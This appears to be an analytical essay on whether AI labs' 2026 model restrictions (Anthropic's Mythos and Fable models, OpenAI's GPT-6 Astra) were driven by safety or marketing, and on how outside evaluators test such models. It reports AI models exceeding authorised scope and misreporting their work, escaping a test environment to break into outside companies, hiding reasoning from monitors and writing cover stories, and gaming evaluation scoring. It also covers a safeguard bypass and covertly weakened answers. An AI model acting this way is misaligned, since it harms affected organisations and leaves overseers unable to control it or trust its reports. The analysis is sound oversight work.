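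Like their 5.2 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect the requests to block, which cover cybersecurity, most topics in biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts at distillation. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 answers instead, and reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity block.

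A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks) in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made some progress towards one in a short test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models, the classifiers limited Fable 5 to about the same performance as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

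The restriction therefore didn't end in June for people who wanted to use the model for hacking, while everyone else gained most of its other abilities. This arrangement fits the stated threat better than the one in April, which also kept the public from using the model for office work or ordinary programming. But if the safeguards weren't ready in April, Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the whole model until they were.

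Press reports also attributed the delay to a shortage of computing power. This is more plausible given Anthropic's plan in June to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge separately for it until the company had enough capacity. If Anthropic was already short of capacity in April, its lost sales are weaker evidence of a safety motive. But a shortage wouldn't mean that the safeguards were ready, and either problem alone could have delayed the release.

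With the June models, Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It said the policy did real harm to its relationships with customers, and it promised not to train models on the data. The policy is better evidence of a safety motive than the lost sales in April, because keeping customers' data saves no computing power and is poor advertising, especially to companies with secrets to protect.

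Anthropic continued to release separate public and restricted versions through the year. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that had three levels of access and accepted applications from qualifying security teams. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 through this programme and a similar one for life scientists.

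### The export order

On 12 June, three days after both June models launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

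This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If it is accurate, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic still claimed that the underlying model, Mythos 5, could find and exploit flaws better than any other model, which is consistent with its account of the bypass as long as the safeguards work.

When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it ran competitors' models on the same flaws. But in its April announcement, it had compared Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, with that of its own Opus 4.6. A comparison with competitors helps a lab that wants to show a finding is unremarkable. Readers also needed one in April, when Anthropic was claiming that its findings were remarkable.

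Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the decision. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

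The order shows that officials took the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that they were right. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with them since at least April, so their alarm wasn't wholly independent of the company's warning. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model, but it couldn't have known in April that this would happen, so the loss is little evidence of its motive then.

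### Weakened answers on AI research

Another of Fable 5's safeguards applied to people building advanced AI models, including those preparing the systems that train large models or designing specialised processors. In the original system card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests without telling the user, who could then mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best it could do. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, which Willison (2026) quoted.

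Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the policy, but in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics found it within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

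Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. By 11 June it had revised the system card, and Opus 4.8 now answered these requests openly, as it did those about hacking. The original policy could also have misled outside evaluators, because a researcher who used Fable 5 to measure how well AI can do AI research would have been testing a weakened model without knowing it.

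Anthropic's safety reason for the policy was that faster progress elsewhere could produce equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who had also written about GPT-2, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for AI research, so the field would keep advancing while power became more unequal. His objection is good if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because the policy slowed only Anthropic's competitors. It is weaker if the danger is careless developers, though the policy applied to requests about advanced AI development whether or not the person asking had good safeguards.

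*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the concealment a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, probably a mixture of competition and safety. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A company with no interest in safety could have wanted the same classifier to enforce that ban.

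### The dispute over motive

Critics had questioned the April announcement well before these events. Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing". He is a competitor, and his own company, OpenAI, had faced a similar charge over GPT-2, but he also knows how an AI lab plans a launch. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, saw the announcement as public relations. The announcement did bring Anthropic publicity, but a true warning would have done so too.

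Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic for announcing its findings without error rates. In the April announcement, the company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but it didn't say how many of the model's reports were wrong. This criticism applies whatever Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, and the company could answer it by publishing the error rate.

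People who found the claim credible pointed to the seriousness of the flaws and to the partners. One flaw had gone unrepaired for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but the maintainers had fixed it by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published hash commitments, short codes that let anyone check later that the company had not changed the details. These claims do well on the second test because they could be publicly disproved.

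The partners could have exposed exaggerated claims about the model. Many had already used it for several weeks when Anthropic made its announcement, so their engineers would have noticed if it found nothing. The partners also included Google and Microsoft, which develop competing AI models and had little reason to publicly support a rival's unfounded claims.

But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though competitors, also stood to gain from Mythos Preview's success, because they all offered it to Glasswing participants through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and fear of AI attacks increases demand for it. Joining the programme showed that these companies thought the model worth using, but not that they thought it too dangerous for anyone else.

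Several of the commercial facts in the case fit both motives:

| Fact | If Anthropic wanted safety | If Anthropic wanted sales |
|---|---|---|
| It admitted large technology companies first | Their software runs on a great many computers | They are valuable customers, and some resell Claude |
| It gave up to $100 million in credits | Defenders could start without waiting for a budget | Partners would come to rely on the model and then pay for it |
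| It announced its revenue on 6 April and Mythos Preview on 7 April | The two announcements happened to fall in the same week | Investors heard about growth and a powerful new model together |
| It was short of computing power | It needed the restriction anyway until the safeguards were ready | It presented a shortage as caution |
| It promoted Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, when it expanded Glasswing | Companies outside the programme could get some protection | The warning created demand for the product |
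| It launched Fable 5 soon after filing for a share listing | The safeguards were ready in June | More revenue would attract investors |

The timing of the revenue announcement is probably the weakest evidence of marketing among these, since a company that makes several announcements a month will often make two on consecutive days. The filing is a little stronger, because RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* also reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion. With so much money at stake, the company had reason to want both a reputation for powerful models and a product that everyone could buy. But it had reason to want that reputation whether or not its warning was true.

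In June, Anthropic charged the same price for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, even though only approved customers could buy Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity block. This fits poorly with the marketing explanation that Anthropic mainly wanted to profit from exclusivity, since it could then have charged more for Mythos 5.

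## Models restricted, delayed or shelved later in 2026

OpenAI soon faced choices like Anthropic's, and Anthropic had to decide what to do with a stronger model it had never offered to anyone. These decisions cost the two labs very different amounts.

| Decision | Stated reason | Who had access | What the lab promoted at the time | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | A model with looser safeguards needs tighter control | Customers who passed the strictest vetting | OpenAI's own security product | Very little |
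| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | "Critical" hacking ability | Paying users, with the strongest hacking features kept for testers | The start of an "AGI era" | Weeks of delay, some training, and computing power for monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | No customers | Its persistence on hard tasks | An upgrade planned for October |
| Model 2, August | An exploratory version never meant for release | Anthropic's staff | Nothing obvious | Possible sales |
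| Anthropic's next model, November | Time to improve security and alignment | Nobody, as training had not begun | Proposals for regulation | At least six weeks |

### Vetted customers and limited launches

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity requests. Customers apply through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to TechRadar, the programme has several levels of verification, and only customers at the highest level can use the model. Anthropic had picked its first partners itself, whereas OpenAI let individuals apply online and companies apply through their sales contacts.

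This restriction fits its stated threat fairly well, because it covers only the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI also gave up little by imposing it. The company used the launch to say that its product Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also presented the programme as preparation for stronger models later in the year, so the launch advertised those models too.

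The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the US government had asked for it. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman said the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Google also limited initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. A limited launch could reflect caution, a shortage of computers or an ordinary trial with large customers, so on its own it doesn't show whether the motive was safety or commercial gain.

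### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to launch

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "critical" means roughly that a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI compared the announcement to one in June 2025, when it described the safeguards it was adding as its models approached a lower threshold for biology.

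OpenAI did better than Anthropic had in April on the first test, a threshold written in advance. Its threshold predated Astra's results, and the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. But on 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders could judge the August decision by the old text but couldn't use it to predict the next one.

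The warning also led OpenAI to pause internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Anthropic, by contrast, had used Mythos Preview heavily internally while withholding it from the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed a large training run for later versions until 28 August.

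OpenAI, however, attributed the two-week pause to an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said Astra took no part. It would have needed to repair its training systems even if Astra had been harmless, so the pause is clearer evidence that OpenAI feared another escape than that Astra was unusually dangerous.

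On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The company allowed a small group of testers to use the model for that work and planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

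The launch came less than four weeks after the first warning. This was consistent with the framework, which allows a Critical model to be sold once safeguards reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests got past the model itself, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch those. Neither announcement gave the original launch date, so it is unclear how many weeks of sales the company lost.

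OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra by welcoming customers to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed cybersecurity among the model's strengths and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

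Two days earlier, OpenAI had explained that its ExploitBench results came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, which ordinary customers would not get. It had also built a second test because it was concerned about contamination (a model having seen test material during training). The launch page therefore advertised an ability that most of its readers could not buy, using a score the company had already expressed doubts about.

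At the launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Companies monitor such models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI responded by monitoring every external use in which Astra operated other software, at what it called "significant compute cost". The overview gave no figure for this. The monitoring is better evidence of a safety motive than a delay would be, because it uses computing power, whereas a delay saves it.

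Both labs were planning share sales at the time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. Astra's launch served both purposes, since OpenAI could present its hacking ability both as an achievement and as something the company had under control.

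### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unflattering reason

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. It had been due to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

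Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised, and less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Zeff reported that the model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, if an AI agent is asked to update a company's records but lacks the password, a lazy agent gives up at once, while an overeager one looks for someone else's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but more inclined to exceed the scope of its task.

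This reason is harder to dismiss as advertising than a warning about hacking. A security team might want a model that can break into computers, but hardly any customer wants one that misreports its own work. OpenAI did mention the model's strengths, including its writing and its ability to finish difficult tasks without help, but a company inventing a reason to impress buyers would be unlikely to say that its model was dishonest.

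OpenAI still had commercial reasons for the decision. An agent that exceeds its instructions is defective as well as dangerous, and selling it could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. The company could also keep selling the previous Astra in the meantime, so it gave up only the extra revenue from an upgrade, which was probably much less than the revenue from the whole product.

News reports differed on how final the decision was. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on future models, while the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. A company loses less by delaying a release than by scrapping it, particularly if a better model soon replaces the shelved one.

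Beaumont also noted that the announcement came the day before Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference and AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The announcement could have helped OpenAI look responsible at the White House. But it also left Altman without a new flagship to promote to the developers, and OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation.

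### Anthropic's Model 2

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to sell, and named it only as Model 2. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release. Staff used it "heavily" for programming, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence.

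This was not a safety rationale, but at least one account attributed the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. That account, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, which labels the entry's summary as AI-generated. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report, which may explain the confusion. Without better evidence, Model 2 does not belong in a count of models that labs have withheld as too dangerous.

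How much Anthropic gave up depends on how good the model was. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of normal progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guessed that Anthropic had specialised the model for internal work, but said the company might also have thought it too dangerous or feared that it would speed up competitors.

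If the first guess is right, few customers would have missed Model 2, and Anthropic kept nearly all of the model's value. The disclosure also did little to promote the company. Anthropic would probably have claimed more if it had wanted to impress investors with a secret model. It described the model as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### What anonymous insiders can show

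On 24 November Axios published a much more alarming account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

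According to Mills, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The companies had not announced either policy. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model could be unsafe even if it never left the company, and that Anthropic might accept costly delays.

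Anonymous employees are a distinct source of evidence because they may have seen the models and can contradict their employer without immediately losing their jobs. Press offices have to consider customers and shareholders when they describe a model. An employee who speaks without permission takes a personal risk and gets no public credit, so if one says that executives underestimate a danger, the statement is hard to explain as company marketing.

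A planned publicity campaign can't be ruled out, though. Readers cannot tell which conversations a company tolerated or encouraged, and staff who own shares might gain if the public believes their employer has an astonishing secret model. The people who complained about profit, which fits poorly with such a campaign, also claimed that the models are extraordinarily powerful, which fits it quite well.

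Two dozen sources are also weak evidence that worry was widespread. If the two companies together had 10,000 employees, two dozen would be about one in 400, and a reporter looking for worried staff could find that many even if most of their colleagues were calm. Some of the sources may not have been employees, since Axios described them as familiar with the debates.

The sources may also have been repeating the same information. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is uncontrollable, and that an employee is twice as likely to be alarmed if it is. Five alarmed employees who had each run their own tests would raise the chance to 89%. If all five had heard about one test at the same meeting, they would count as one source, and the chance would rise only to 33%.

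Above all, Mills's account doesn't describe the tests. OpenAI had already said that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but it had found this largely by instructing the model to try. Mills doesn't say whether the sources saw Astra hide its reasoning when told to, which would show a worrying ability, or unprompted, which would mean it was already misbehaving. The account's most striking quotation is a researcher's prediction about future models, that those smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

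Statements from named people support some of the account. Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Jain had described dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra. An earlier report, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), had quoted a single unnamed source on researchers' "real concern" after the Hugging Face break-in. Together, the three statements make it likely that the worry inside the labs was real and based on test results, but they don't establish that the models were beyond control.

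Outsiders can question people who give their names. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If they testified, they could explain which model they had tested and what it did. But named people don't always give such detail. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, warned publicly in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a claim that is no easier to check than an anonymous one.

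Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of the Axios story. If alarming reports reliably made AI companies more valuable, the shares might have risen instead. The fall is weak evidence against the marketing theory, because AI shares in general fell sharply that month.

### When the public hears little

Anthropic's reply to Axios points to a danger that people arguing about hype often overlook. A lab can withhold a powerful model from the public, use it every day and say almost nothing about it. Withholding it protects the public from criminals who would have misused it, but not from the model's own behaviour or from careless use by the lab.

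Internal models have caused harm outside the companies that built them. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mills. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and one of the intrusions involved an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE. The company found the intrusions by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. Thezvi says it began this review only after the events at OpenAI.

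Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May. It reported this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In one case the model had guessed passwords, and in the other two it had found passwords and credentials in a public repository. Embarrassment and legal risk explain the four-month silence better than marketing does, because a lab that mainly wanted to frighten people into admiring its technology would have had little reason to keep quiet.

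Even a lab that publishes a great deal may not draw attention to its most serious failures. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and most coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* instead highlighted the report's disclosure that the company had left those filters off for eleven months during exchanges with its contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers had to get past the news of a mysterious stronger model to find it.

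The report also covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not done so. By November the company had moved on to newer internal models. thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of one called Model 3, and notes that an early version, which METR tested, was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. He believes the company was already using a stronger Model 4 internally.

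A lab that uses its best model to develop the next one gains an advantage without having to announce the model. Announcing a restricted model brings publicity, but it also attracts regulators, critics and competitors. If critics treat every such announcement as a sales trick, labs have another reason to say nothing, but believing every warning would reward exaggeration. Requiring labs to report on their internal models would reduce both problems, because disclosure would no longer depend on whether a lab expected to benefit.

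On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed rules under which labs would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research their successors.

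Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models, but Mathur and KTVU described only the delay in training. A company that postpones training can still sell the models it has already built.

The delay was a real sacrifice if the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, as Amodei said. Anthropic would use part of the time to set up computing systems that are harder to break into, which protect its trade secrets as well as the public, since thieves might misuse a stolen model. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so it could not have increased the price at which the company sold shares in that debut.

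## Tests by evaluators who were given access

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tested Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting its release. AISI has no model to sell, although it depended on Anthropic for access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, both run on computers set up for the purpose.

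In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each of these challenges tests only one skill, though, and a real attack needs many in sequence.

AISI therefore also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

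Performance varied between attempts, which the average doesn't show. If three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since a model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

AISI ran OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.4, on the same network, providing the comparison with competitors that Anthropic's April announcement had lacked. AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim that its new model was ahead.

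The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many real organisations probably have weak defences, so the result supports a warning to them, but not a claim that the model could break into anything.

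Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure shows little about its skill with the industrial equipment.

The results also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. Its limit was 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that point, so an attacker with more money might do better. At the price Anthropic set for its partners, an attempt of that length would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. A sceptic with Anthropic's permission to use the model could pay up to $125,000 to repeat all ten attempts.

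### When a rival model matched the result

In May the institute reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 thus matched the first Mythos result, and OpenAI offered it much more widely.

Once a second company's model had reached the same score, nobody could use the original result to argue that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, though it could still be dangerous. The matching score also makes it less likely that Anthropic had exaggerated the ability.

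The May results matter more for the restriction than for the warning. Withholding a model does little good once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, which is the point of the third test. How much of that ability they could get from GPT-5.5 depends on its safeguards. Evaluators often test a model with fewer safeguards than customers face, so someone with an ordinary account might have got much less out of GPT-5.5 than the institute did.

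Anthropic's newer checkpoint may still have been ahead, but with only ten attempts each, a gap between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

### How test conditions make a headline

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model received scores of 62.7% in one set-up of the ARC-AGI-3 test and 99.9% in another. The test's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself, and people can solve all of them.

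The set-ups used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and can control, for example, how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness favours no company. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features designed by its developer, in this case OpenAI's method of managing what remains available to Astra.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as its like-for-like figure, so it is the one to use when comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% may be more useful to customers who will use Astra with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at a time when it was advertising the start of an AGI era, but the claim is true only with the second harness. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

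For a dangerous ability, the higher score is often more relevant, because a determined attacker will also build good software around a model. A lab that tests its model with a crude harness can miss a danger. But a lab that uses an elaborate harness for its new model and a plain one for the old can make ordinary progress look much larger than it is.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it gave three time horizons instead of one and did not consider the figures robust.

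A model's measured time horizon can depend partly on how the tester counts cheating. In an invented example, a model completes 4 of 10 eight-hour tasks honestly and gets a passing score on 3 more by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 70% if those 3 count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% (4 of 7) if they are left out. If the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, it is above eight hours unless cheating counts as failure. A lab that wanted to impress investors could quote the longest horizon, and one that wanted to reassure a regulator could quote the shortest, without either saying anything false. Such selective quoting is harder when the evaluator publishes all the figures.

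Even a careful test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was hard to know whether results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when evaluators test groups of AI agents instead of single models, because more things can vary.

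### What an evaluator needs to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the lab tells them | Time | When it might suit |
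|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the answers and the model's reasoning, and switch off filters | Topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on their own data and see how likely it was to choose other words | How the lab ran its own tests, and the settings it uses | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
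| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full test reports, a breakdown of the training data, rules for staff access | More than 20 working days | A release that depends on the result |

Deeper access helps evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator with AL2 access can see the probabilities the model assigns to words and may be able to estimate the risk directly. Retraining the model can also reveal abilities that its refusals normally hide.

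Evaluators with more access can also correct false alarms. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and context can repeat their tests and are less likely to overstate a danger. If a lab is exaggerating a danger, hurried evaluators could confirm a claim that they would have rejected after a longer study.

Labs have some reason to hesitate over AL3, because someone who can inspect a model's inner workings may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and in extreme cases its weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by keeping the model on the lab's own servers or having evaluators work on site. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such access on a model with private weights. They thought labs could clearly provide AL2.

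Evaluators often get much less time than even AL1 requires. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. If such a short test finds nothing alarming, that is weak evidence that the model is safe and weak evidence that the lab has exaggerated.

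Which safeguards an evaluator should switch off depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model can hack, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, but to find out whether a public release is safe, they need the version the public will get. Charnock and colleagues mention developers that report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. OpenAI did the reverse when it advertised Astra with a hacking score from a configuration that ordinary customers couldn't use. Readers need both results, each clearly labeled.

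Labs have sometimes shared a lot of information with evaluators. METR reported that, for its study of internal AI agents in early 2026, each of the four participating labs provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private data on how the lab used and monitored AI.

Private documents can change what an evaluator concludes. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

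The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower one. Anthropic was playing down its progress, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. The understatement was convenient for another reason: METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in this area.

METR made its own estimate, using internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It found that scores on Anthropic's general index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The gap between the two figures is a good reason to give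 evaluators data as well as interviews. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and someone who finishes one task 12 times faster may still have to wait for other parts of the work.

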